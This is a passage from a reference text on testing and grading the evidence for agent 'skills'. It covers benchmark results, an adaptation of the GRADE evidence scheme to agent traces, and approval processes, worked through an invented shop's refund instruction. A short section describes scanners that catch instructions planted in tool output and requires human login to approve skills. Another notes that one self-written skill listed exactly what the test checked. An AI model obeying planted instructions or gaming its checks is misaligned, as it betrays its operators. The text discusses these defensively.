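Controlled tests show large benefits from skills that people have written or selected. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Each combination attempted each of 87 tasks three times with human-curated skills and three times without. Every run started in a fresh copy of the task's environment, and a fixed test script checked whether the agent had passed. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9%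 to 50.5%, and the gains for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier version of the benchmark, with seven combinations, in which the average gain was 16.2 points.

A typical stored instruction will probably help less than the benchmark's skills did, because those skills came from the top quarter for quality and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The test also did not control for the extra text that a skill adds to the prompt. Li and colleagues say future tests should compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

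Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points (4 of the 54 runs in each group), so chance could explain many of these losses. But the researchers also found plausible causes when they read the records of such runs. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better method the agent would have used by default.

Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves, using three of the combinations. In one session, an agent inspected the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with those skills. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than without any skills.

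This is weaker evidence against learned instructions than it seems, because the agent that wrote the skills had no finished attempt or verified outcome to learn from. In the runs that the researchers audited from two of the three combinations, 10 of 12 agents never opened the skills, so the skills' advice can't have caused those failures. In another case, an agent followed its own skill's advice about units and got an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that reading of the units too. The clearest success for a self-written skill was no more informative, because the skill listed exactly the items that the test would check.

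Other studies are more favourable to skills written by models. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that generated skills reliably beat having no skill, although the best method closed only about 45% of the gap to human-written ones. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks and found that skills written by a model often did better than handcrafted ones. The average benefit of skills was only 2.8 points, and even that is somewhat generous because it uses whichever kind of skill did better.

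### Old tasks and new tasks

Chalef and colleagues tested instructions that come from actual experience. A strong model attempted every task in three benchmarks, and Zep made skills from the attempts verified as successful. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, each at two or three levels of reasoning effort. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

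Zep AI ran this evaluation of its own product, and the executors repeated tasks that the teacher had already attempted. The results for bank customer service show how much that matters:

| Teacher's result in four attempts | Tasks | Gain from skills, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four | 40 | 17.0 | 11.6 to 22.3 |
| Passed one to three | 27 | 5.0 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Passed none | 30 | 0.6 | −2.2 to 4.0 |

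On these tasks, the skills mainly helped cheaper models repeat what a stronger one had done. That is useful to a company with recurring work, but it is weak evidence that an instruction will help with a new kind of case. Skills also made results worse on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On the office and IT tasks, skills won 73 to 94 of the 625 tasks in each comparison and lost 14 to 32, where a win means the executor passed at least two of three runs with skills and at most one without.

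A smaller experiment by the same team did use new tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned skills from its own runs at ALFWorld's simulated household chores and then played games set in rooms it had not seen. Every prompt included one solved game as an example. When the example was always the same simple chore, the skills raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the example matched the type of chore, they raised it from 74.6% to 82.8%. A matching example without skills therefore worked almost as well as the fixed example with them. The effect of an instruction depends on what else is in the agent's prompt, so a control run should include everything the agent would normally have.

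An instruction can also look good on the cases that produced it and fail elsewhere. Belikova and colleagues had several memory systems use training tasks to improve handcrafted skills for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. EvoSkill, given a narrow range of experience, gained 14.9 points on the training tasks but lost 2.7 on unseen tasks. Hermes, given more varied experience, gained 3.7 points on the training tasks and 18.0 on unseen ones.

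A change of purpose can do similar damage. Belikova and colleagues made two versions of a skill for PDF files, one adapted to the work of project managers and the other to that of data scientists. The project managers' version raised scores by 11.7 points in its own role and the data scientists' version by 6.2, but using either version in the other role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. To know whether the refund instruction works in general, the shop should test it on tickets the agent didn't use to write it, including tickets from other payment providers if the agent will use it there.

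### Separating the instruction from other kinds of learning

Agents that store skills usually keep other information too, so an improvement over time may have little to do with the skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, ordered so that lessons from earlier tasks could help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or change skills. The study tested three models. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, the average score was higher when the model worked through the tasks in order than when it started each task afresh.

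The researchers then added a third condition, in which agents kept the earlier conversation and feedback but could not write skills. They tested it with two models in three fields:

| Condition | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 0.469 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback, no skills | 0.585 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback, with skills | 0.582 |

On average, writing the skills down added nothing to what the agents gained from their history. Without the middle row, a reader could easily have credited the skills with the whole improvement of 0.113.

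The average doesn't show how results differed by kind of task. Agents with skills did better on questions with one exact answer in five of the six combinations and tied in the other, but they did worse on open-ended questions in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures and strict output formats but can tie an agent too closely to earlier solutions on other tasks. A refund is a fixed procedure, so this result is mildly encouraging for the shop.

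The agents without skills could still consult their history. A support agent that starts a new session for each customer has no such history, so a written instruction may be its only way to carry a lesson forward. The shop's control runs should match its own practice by using a fresh session with the usual prompt and tools but without the refund instruction.

### Instructions that depend on one another

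So far, each comparison has treated an instruction, or a whole set of them, as a single thing to add or remove. In a library, the effect of one instruction can depend on the others. Suppose that the shop's agent has a second instruction: "Before sending any refund, check whether the provider has already paid it." The invented results for 100 timeouts are:

| Instructions available | Successful refunds |
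|---|---|
| Neither | 85 |
| Only "send it again" | 90 |
| Only "check first" | 85 |
| Both | 100 |

"Check first" appears useless when tested alone, because the agent learns that the refund is missing but doesn't reliably send it again. Yet removing it from the full library leads to ten fewer successful refunds, and removing "send it again" leads to 15 fewer. These losses add up to 25, more than the 15 successes the two instructions add together, because each loss includes the benefit of combining them.

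The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the benefit without counting any of it twice. It averages what an instruction adds over every possible order of adding the instructions to the library. "Send it again" adds 5 successes if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 10. "Check first" adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 5. The shop has to test four versions of the library for two instructions and would have to test 1,024 for ten, so in practice researchers test a sample of the combinations.

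Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, tested for such dependence in an agent whose skills tell it what to store in memory. They removed one skill at a time and compared the agent's answers to the same 314 questions about long conversations. Removing the skill for inserting new facts lowered the score by 8.4 points. When they first removed a skill for recording relationships, removing the insertion skill lowered the score by only 1.8 points. Most of the insertion skill's apparent value therefore depended on the relationship skill, but each estimate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the size of the difference between them is also uncertain.

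That uncertainty is a problem for systems that accept skills on the basis of small improvements. Zhao and colleagues studied a system that had accepted one skill after the average score rose by 0.6 points. When they tested the skill by removing it, they found an effect of −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also found that the system's later additions to a library, each of which had passed the same kind of check, together lowered the average score over three benchmarks by 1.38 points, with losses on two and a gain on the third.

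The number of skills may also matter. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Skills may interfere with each other, but SkillsBench did not assign the number of skills at random. Tasks that need four or more skills may be harder to improve performance on, which would be another case of confounding by indication.

A better design varies the agent's skills separately from the rest of its memory. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test in which agents work with no skill, a skill picked for the task, or a library from which they must choose, each with and without memory of earlier work. The paper's first version presents the design but no results.

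## Grading how certain the evidence is

In the invented shop, the agent has resent 20 timed-out refunds, and the bank shows exactly one payment for 18 of them. The shop could add evidence from control runs, tests on a copy of the payment system, or tickets from a second provider, and each kind would deserve a different amount of trust. Medical reviewers use two main schemes to grade mixed evidence. The Oxford levels rank study designs, while GRADE uses the design only as a starting point.

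### The Oxford levels

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine issued the current version of its levels in 2011 as a short table. It ranks types of study from level 1, the strongest, to level 5, and the ranking depends on the question. For whether a treatment helps, the order is:

| Level | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A systematic review of randomised trials, or of trials in which single patients alternate between treatments |
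| 2 | One randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | A study that follows treated and untreated groups without random assignment |
| 4 | A case series, a case-control study, or a comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Reasoning from how the treatment should work |

A recent random survey of local people is the best evidence of how common a disease is, because a trial doesn't measure how many people are ill. Likewise, the shop should check a random sample of its own recent timeouts to learn how often a timeout hides a completed payment. It needs a comparison to learn whether the instruction helps, but its 20 refunds have no control group, so they are a case series, which is level 4 evidence.

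The Oxford group meant the table as a shortcut for busy doctors looking for the likely best evidence. Its footnotes let readers move evidence down a level for poor quality, imprecise or inconsistent results, a poor match with the question or a very small effect. They can also move it up for a large effect. The table includes no instructions for making these adjustments, so a hurried reader will probably rank evidence by study design alone.

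### Why GRADE goes beyond study design

Ranking evidence by study design alone can overrate it as well as underrate it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes two antibody treatments for covid-19 that the World Health Organization recommended after randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths. Then the virus changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies worked much less well against the new variants. The guideline panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against both treatments. A ranking by design would have kept the trials near the top, because their design had not changed.

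A study with no control group can still provide good evidence. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.64 per 1,000 with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Few people who haven't had a colonoscopy have either problem in a given month, so the study measures the harm as reliably as a rigorous trial would.

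GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A working group began developing it in 2000, when medical organisations used many incompatible grading scales. A seven-part series in the medical journal BMJ sets out the current short form, Core GRADE. According to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), 20 years of separate GRADE papers had left users with outdated, poorly organised guidance.

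GRADE has four levels of certainty. The review protocol *Epidemiology, tumour characteristics, treatment and outcomes associated with spinal nerve sheath tumours* reproduces their definitions from the GRADE Handbook. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* lists the wording that reviewers use at each level.

| Certainty | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is almost certainly close to the estimate | The treatment increases recovery |
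| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it may differ substantially | It probably increases recovery |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | It may increase recovery |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate | It is uncertain whether it increases recovery |

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the grade more specifically, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The threshold can be zero or the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

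Reviewers begin with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For the shop, the population could be refunds that time out at its current provider, the intervention an agent with the instruction, the comparison the same agent without it, and the outcome exactly one payment after five days.

The study design then sets the starting level, which is high for randomised trials and low for observational studies. Observational studies start lower because the groups they compare may differ in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. A case series also starts as low, but Guyatt and colleagues say reviewers should almost always reduce it to very low because it has no untreated patients for comparison. The colonoscopy study is an exception because doctors already know that healthy bowels hardly ever perforate.

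### Five reasons to lower the grade

Risk of bias comes from flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as losing contact with many patients. Reviewers class each study as having a low or high risk. If high-risk studies carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight in the combined result, reviewers usually lower the grade. Otherwise they check whether the high-risk and low-risk studies agree. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, six high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, but three low-risk trials suggested only 1.0 day. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials and did not lower the grade. If the two groups had produced similar results, the reviewers could have used all nine trials, because a flawed study can still produce an accurate result.

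Inconsistency means that studies give clearly different results and reviewers can't explain why. Reviewers should name possible explanations, such as a difference in dose, before they see the results.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the evidence. The studies may have tested an old version of a device or compared a new drug with an outdated one. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial of nortriptyline for quitting smoking, in which only 59% of the treatment group were still taking the drug after four weeks. The trial is indirect evidence for a smoker who plans to take every dose, but it may be direct evidence for a health service that wants to know the effect of offering the drug.

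Imprecision is uncertainty caused by small numbers. Reviewers check whether the 95% confidence interval crosses their threshold, which here is the smallest effect that matters. In one analysis, steroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest reduction that matters is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above the threshold and the grade stays the same. If it is 10, the interval crosses the threshold and reviewers lower the grade. They usually lower it by two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

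Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Twenty-two of the other 36 were never published, and 11 were published as if their results were positive. Reviewers can suspect publication bias without finding a missing trial, for example when every available study is small and a manufacturer paid for most of them.

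### Three reasons to raise it

Reviewers can raise the grade of well-conducted observational studies, and the reason they most often give is a large effect. They consider raising the grade by one level if a treatment more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. In one review, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times higher for babies who slept on their fronts than for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the grade by one level.

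A grade can also rise if larger doses produce larger effects, but this pattern can mislead. Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with the amount of coffee people drank. Smoking turned out to explain the link, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

Earlier GRADE guidance, summarised in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, includes a third reason to raise a grade, the expected effect of any remaining confounding. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others, the drug's real benefit is probably larger than it looks, because the bias worked against it. Core GRADE lists only the first two reasons, although its users consider the direction of a bias when they decide whether to lower a grade.

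Reviewers repeat the whole process for each outcome. In Cochrane's summary tables, each important outcome has its own row, up to seven. One review could therefore find high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but very low certainty that it prevents strokes.

### Surrogate outcomes and the CAST trial

Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome, a result that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. A well-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths.

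Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so treatment had already worked for all of them by the surrogate measure. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to one of the two drugs or its placebo.

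After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the additional deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. The measurements of abnormal heartbeats were accurate, but a drug that suppressed those beats could still cause a fatal rhythm in another way.

Some surrogates can still be useful despite CAST. Guyatt and colleagues lower the grade by one or two levels, depending on how likely a change in the surrogate is to change the outcome that matters. For patients with kidney failure, they suggest lowering it one level when bone density stands in for fractures, and two when blood calcium and phosphate do.

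A closed ticket could mislead the shop in the same way. It is a good sign of a single payment as long as the agent sends each refund only once. An instruction to resend refunds weakens that connection, so it can increase both closed tickets and double payments.

### How far graders agree, and what critics object to

GRADE depends on judgment, so two reviewers can grade the same evidence differently. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) measured this in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*. After training, ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group independently graded the evidence for 16 outcomes. When they relied on an overall impression, reliability for a pair of raters was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the members, where 1 means perfect agreement. When they followed GRADE, it rose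 to 0.66 and 0.72, respectively.

These are good results for trained people, but some of the researchers had helped develop GRADE. Berkman and colleagues (2013) tested a related method in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity of the evidence in systematic reviews* and found that experienced reviewers often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, especially when it mixed trials with observational studies. The evidence in an agent's traces will often be at least as mixed.

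Core GRADE leaves some of these differences unresolved. Guyatt and colleagues report low agreement between users of RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials. They also compare three reviews that classed a study as high risk after one serious flaw, two flaws out of seven, and three out of eight, respectively. They consider one or two flaws a reasonable threshold, but doubt that anyone can prove which is right, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They recommend that reviewers state and explain their threshold. They acknowledge that users also find it hard to decide whether to lower a grade by one level or two.

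Another objection is that GRADE undervalues observational research, which may be the only evidence available on questions such as the harm from smoking. Its defenders can reply that it has rules for raising a grade. Reviewers can also use ROBINS-I, a tool that counts remaining confounding as part of the risk of bias, instead of starting the evidence at a lower grade to allow for it. Both approaches should lead to the same final grade, though reviewers often find ROBINS-I slow and hard to use correctly.

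Misuse of GRADE is a more practical problem. In *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ, a reader complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* found that only 60 of 445 reviews in leading urology and nephrology journals reported using GRADE, and some of those wrongly graded individual studies instead of the whole body of evidence for an outcome.

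Automation can bring back the ranking of evidence by study design that GRADE was meant to replace. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes marking schemes for medical questions by imitating a GRADE review. The agent notes limitations such as bias and indirectness, but it searches for evidence along what they call the GRADE "evidence ladder", with guidelines at the top and observational studies near the bottom.

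GRADE ratings still depend on reviewers' judgment. The advantage of GRADE over a single overall impression is that reviewers who disagree can find the step where their judgments differ, such as whether a surrogate outcome should lower the certainty rating by one level or two.

### Questions to ask about traces

The following translation of GRADE is this reference's own proposal and is untested.

| GRADE step | Question about an agent's traces |
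|---|---|
| Starting level | Did a program assign the instruction at random, or run the same tasks with and without it? If so, start at high. If not, start at low. |
| Risk of bias | Could the agent see or influence the check? Did the runs with and without the instruction use the same model, tools and prompt? Are any outcomes missing? |
| Inconsistency | Do results differ between providers, task types or weeks without a known reason? |
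| Indirectness | Do the traces match the model, software versions and tasks for which the agent will use the instruction? Is the recorded outcome the one that matters? |
| Imprecision | Does the interval for the effect cross the smallest difference that would change the decision? |
| Publication bias | Does the record include failed and abandoned attempts, or only successes? |
| Large effect | Did the task nearly always fail without the instruction and succeed with it? |
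| Dose-response | Does doing more of what the instruction recommends produce more of the effect? |
| Opposing confounding | Did agents use the instruction on harder tasks and still do better? |

Some grading steps need different weights for agents than in medicine. A difference between patient groups is seldom a reason to lower a grade, because relative effects are usually similar, but a change of model is a bigger concern. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes and tests a library of skills for a particular model. Giving these libraries to other models improved scores in all 18 combinations, but every model did better with its own library. On ALFWorld's simulated household chores, the small model Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 32.1% of tasks without skills, 64.9% with a library made for Claude Opus 4.6, and 88.1% with its own. The shop could therefore have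 some confidence that an instruction tested on one model will help another, but much less confidence in the size of the benefit.

Large effects are probably more common in software than in medicine. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that cannot install a Python package on a stripped-down system until it installs a missing system library. If the installation fails every time without an instruction to install the library first and works every time with it, a handful of traces is convincing even without a formal experiment. Similarly, a doctor needs no trial to see that insulin works in a diabetic emergency. GRADE's exact thresholds may not apply to software, however, because they come from models of confounding in medical studies.

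Missing traces need attention because common design choices produce them. Zep Agent Skills doesn't count a use of a skill as a trial if the attempt ends as abandoned or unknown. Suppose the shop's agent abandoned ten refunds besides the 20 with verified outcomes. If all ten had failed, the success rate would be 60% (18 of 30) instead of 90%. MSCE, Tang and colleagues' system, matches a trace to a procedure only if the trace's value is at least 0.1. An outright failure may therefore never count against the procedure's estimated gain, although it lowers the reliability score of a finished skill.

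### Grading the refund instruction

Suppose the shop decides that a difference of one successful refund in 100 would matter. The grade for the instruction's benefit then depends on the evidence that the shop has collected:

| Invented evidence | Start | Reasons to lower | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 tickets closed, no control runs | Low | No comparison, surrogate outcome | Very low |
| 18 of 20 refunds paid exactly once, no control runs | Low | No comparison | Very low |
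| 20 refunds with the instruction and 20 without, assigned at random and checked with the bank | High | Interval from −15 to +25 points (two levels) | Low |
| 700 refunds in each group, assigned at random and checked with the bank | High | None, if the provider's software stays the same | High |

In the first row, the outcome comes from the ticket system, where "ticket closed" is a surrogate for "paid once". The grade is very low despite 18 successes in 20. Checking the bank records removes the surrogate but leaves the grade unchanged, because there is still no comparison. In the last row, the success rates of 90% and 85% differ by 5 points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points, entirely above the one-point threshold. If the provider changed its software, the older results would become indirect evidence.

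When each outcome is graded separately, the 20 uncontrolled refunds are better evidence about harm than about benefit. An agent that never resends a refund can't pay a customer twice by resending, so the shop can estimate this risk without a control group, just as doctors can for bowel perforations after a colonoscopy. Suppose the bank records show that both unsuccessful refunds were double payments. The observed rate is then 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 30%. If the shop can accept at most one double payment in 100, the whole interval is above its limit. A careful reviewer might still lower the grade from high to moderate because there were only two cases. The shop would then have very low certainty that the instruction helps and moderate certainty that resending does unacceptable harm.

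### The grades that agent systems use

Several agent systems already label skills by how well established they are:

| System | States | How a skill advances |
|---|---|---|
| Zep Agent Skills | Provisional, corroborated, established | One attempt family makes it provisional, two or more make it corroborated, and a high enough trust value makes it established |
| MSCE | Probationary, active, archived | It becomes active after at least one use if its smoothed success rate exceeds 0.6 |
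| EvoMoSkill | Candidate, apprentice, established, retired | A candidate must beat the existing library in repeated comparisons and pass a check on separate tasks before it becomes an apprentice |

The tiers in Zep and MSCE mostly count successes. With four verified attempt families and 18 successes, the refund instruction would be at least "corroborated" in Zep and "active" in MSCE. Neither label indicates whether there were control runs, whether the outcome was a surrogate, or whether the traces came from a different model.

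More data would make the labels more misleading. If the shop accepted the provider's confirmations as proof, the original 100 timeouts would count as 100 successes, including those that led to double payments. Zep's trust value would be 0.96, and MSCE's reliability score would be 0.99. Under the proposed translation of GRADE, the certainty of the evidence for a benefit would still be very low, because adding more uncontrolled cases judged by the wrong outcome reduces only the imprecision.

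The systems address some of these problems elsewhere. Zep's rules on who may verify an outcome reduce one source of bias, and its fields for tools and environments limit where an agent applies a skill. MSCE writes a new procedure only when it has evidence from at least two separate episodes. But a reviewer who sees only "established" or "active" can't tell how well a skill did on these points.

EvoMoSkill comes closest to a graded judgment because it uses control runs. To test a skill meant for one type of task, it runs the same tasks three times with the old library and three times with the new skill. The skill must produce a minimum number of extra successes without causing failures in too many tasks that the old library solved every time.

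Comparing a new skill with past runs also guards against an unusually poor control run. For example, the old library might solve a task in none of today's three runs but have solved it 60% of the time in the past. If the new skill succeeds twice in three runs, it gains two successes over today's control runs but only 0.2 over the 1.8 that the past rate predicts. The skill has to reach the required gain in both comparisons.

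These checks improve the final library. When Feng and colleagues removed the limit on broken tasks, test scores fell in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 6.4 points on average. Removing the check on separate tasks lowered scores in eight of the nine.

Even these comparisons can mislead if they measure the wrong outcome. If the shop defined success as a closed ticket, the refund instruction could beat the old library in every run and pass the check on separate tasks, while some customers received two payments. The shop could expose this problem by storing the reasons for a grade beside the label, for example "active, very low certainty: no control runs, surrogate outcome". A program could fill in much of that line from the trace records, but someone who knows the business would still have to decide whether a closed ticket is the outcome that matters.

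## Admitting an instruction and deciding who approves it

The invented shop has graded the evidence for its refund instruction. It has very low certainty that resending a timed-out refund helps, and moderate certainty that resending does unacceptable harm. Someone still has to weigh that harm against the staff time the instruction saves, and decide whether to admit the drafted instruction, which means making it available for the agent to use.

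### From evidence to advice in medicine

Panels that use GRADE make decisions using a list of questions called the evidence-to-decision framework. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework* (Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2016) reports on its use by 15 international panels. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on allergies in children, lists what its panel considered: the size of the problem, the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, costs, value for money, fairness, and whether people would accept the test and could carry it out. Because certainty was only one of these considerations, the panel could make a strong recommendation on moderate evidence.

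A recommendation has a direction (for or against) and a strength. In the World Health Organization's guideline on blood pressure drugs, *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, a strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and a conditional one means that they probably do. According to the table of definitions in *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, and policymakers can usually adopt it as a rule. Most would also follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so doctors should take time to find out what each patient wants.

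A panel can also decline to make a recommendation. *World Health Organization recommendations on the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis, 2020 update* contains two new conditional recommendations based on very low certainty evidence. The panel made none on two other questions, partly because hidden differences between patient groups might have distorted the results.

Agents need the same choices, but an agent may not recognise an exception as a doctor would. One simple way to adapt the choices, so far untested, is to let the agent follow a strong instruction on its own and have a person confirm each use of a conditional one. If a panel would make no recommendation, the draft instruction stays out of the library.

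### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE permits a strong recommendation on weak evidence in certain situations. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* gives two examples: a serious threat to health, and a choice between options that may work equally well but one is clearly less risky or less costly. In both, the panel places a high value on avoiding harm.

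*Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* adds reasons for strong advice from public health. Some measures are already in wide use without apparent harm, such as letting people who plan a pregnancy manage their own folic acid supplements. Others meet a pressing need and have no known harm, such as decent living conditions for rural health workers. The Spanish guideline *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis* also allows strong advice that reflects widely accepted standards of care. This reason is more doubtful, because many doctors had accepted the heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial.

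Strong recommendations are often based on weak evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found this in 96 of the 151 strong recommendations (63.6%) it counted in national guidelines. Of these 96, 60 had very low certainty evidence, 18 had low certainty evidence and 18 had no studies. The share varied from 6% to 100% between guidelines. Three of the five guidelines at 100% dealt with emergencies, such as life-threatening bleeding during surgery, where a panel cannot reasonably tell doctors to wait for a trial.

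The count doesn't show how many of these recommendations were mistakes. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* gives a better indication, because its reviewers judged whether each mismatch between a recommendation's strength and its evidence was appropriate. They judged 91 of 104 mismatches (87.5%) appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 (3.8%) in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. Some panels can justify a mismatch, so finding one is a reason to ask for the panel's argument.

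Most of the accepted arguments depend on the advice doing little harm, or on inaction doing great harm. The refund instruction meets neither condition. The opposite instruction, "If a refund times out, pass the ticket to a person", is much easier to justify. The customer still gets the money, and a person can first check whether the provider has already paid. The shop could reasonably adopt it as a strong instruction today on the same weak evidence.

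### Who decides, and who prepares the evidence

A guideline panel usually includes specialists, other clinicians who will use the advice, an expert in research methods and often patients. Many guideline organisations have a separate team find and grade the studies, so a surgeon who believes in an operation can't choose which trials count but can still tell the panel what those trials overlooked.

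Panel members also declare conflicts of interest, such as fees from a drug's manufacturer, and a member with a serious conflict may lose the right to vote. Financial conflicts are the easiest to identify, but a specialist whose reputation depends on a procedure also has a stake in it.

Panels also need a rule for disagreements. For the guideline described in *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension*, panel members voted and commented online, then discussed the results in two videoconferences. They adopted a recommendation if more than 60% agreed. Where they had too little data for a pooled analysis, they issued a "practice point" based on consensus, so readers could distinguish it from a recommendation.

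A vote doesn't help if the voters all miss the same problem. The editorial *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines* argues that expert opinion is subjective and prone to bias, and commits a gastroenterology journal to publishing only guidelines that follow GRADE's steps without improvised changes.

In the invented shop, the support manager has a conflict of interest. The refund instruction would help the manager meet a target for closed tickets, but the accounts department would have to trace the double payments. The support manager should therefore not approve the instruction alone. An engineer with no stake in the target could prepare the traces and control runs, and support and accounts could then decide together.

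### What MSCE and Zep check

MSCE admits skills without human approval. It requires evidence from two episodes, an estimated gain above zero, and a stable procedure, meaning one whose trigger, steps and limits fit recent traces without a major rewrite. A model then writes the skill from the supporting traces and uses contrary ones to narrow its scope.

Ordinary code makes the last check, confirming that the draft skill has all the required fields, cites only traces from its own evidence and names only tools that appear in those traces. It also tests whether the draft contains invented commands or departs from the traces. MSCE discards drafts that fail and puts the rest on probation.

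The requirement for two episodes is weaker than it sounds, because both can come from one conversation with one user. Tang and colleagues count a correction as part of the previous episode, but a follow-up request with the same goal as the start of a new one. The main experiments also don't show how many bad skills the checks stop, because the researchers removed whole components, such as skill writing, rather than individual checks.

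Zep Agent Skills puts more emphasis on where the text of a skill came from. Its scanners, which combine fixed rules with a model, check each proposal and later the finished draft for personal data and for instructions that came from a tool's output. This is partly to catch planted instructions, since an attacker may control some of the text an agent reads while working. A reviewer should therefore know the source of every step before approving a skill.

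Zep then checks the skill's scope, whether its evidence has been verified, whether it conflicts with existing skills, and whether it passes any evaluations the customer requires. Zep rejects a draft that fails an evaluation, along with any related changes, and holds a draft if a result is missing.

In automatic mode, the default, Zep admits every draft that passes. Chalef and colleagues chose this default so that a procedure can help on the next run instead of waiting for a reviewer. In manual mode, a person must approve each draft. A customer can also combine the two by limiting automatic approval to certain kinds of task or requiring a person's approval for any skill that uses certain tools. That person must be logged in, so an agent can't approve a draft with a program's access key.

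Zep can admit a skill that has only one attempt family behind it, because some procedures run so rarely that a second success may take a long time. Such a skill faces stricter checks. It must not contain identifiers from the original case, and it can apply only to the tools and environments in the evidence. These limits reduce the damage a bad skill can do, but they don't test whether its advice is right.

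The refund instruction would probably pass both systems. It has support from several tickets and a positive estimated gain under MSCE's formula, it contains no customer names, and it uses only the payment tool that appears in its traces. The shop could stop it in Zep with one setting that requires a person to approve every skill that uses the payment tool.

### Testing a draft on held-out tasks

Other systems test how an agent behaves with a draft on held-out tasks, which played no part in writing it. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one model attempts tasks and a separate model proposes a few edits to its skill. The system accepts the edited skill only if it scores higher than the current one on the held-out set, and it rejects ties. The final skills had only one to four accepted edits. On a third set of tasks, they raised GPT-5.5's average score over six benchmarks from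 58.8 to 82.3. SkillOpt matched or beat every rival method in all 52 comparisons.

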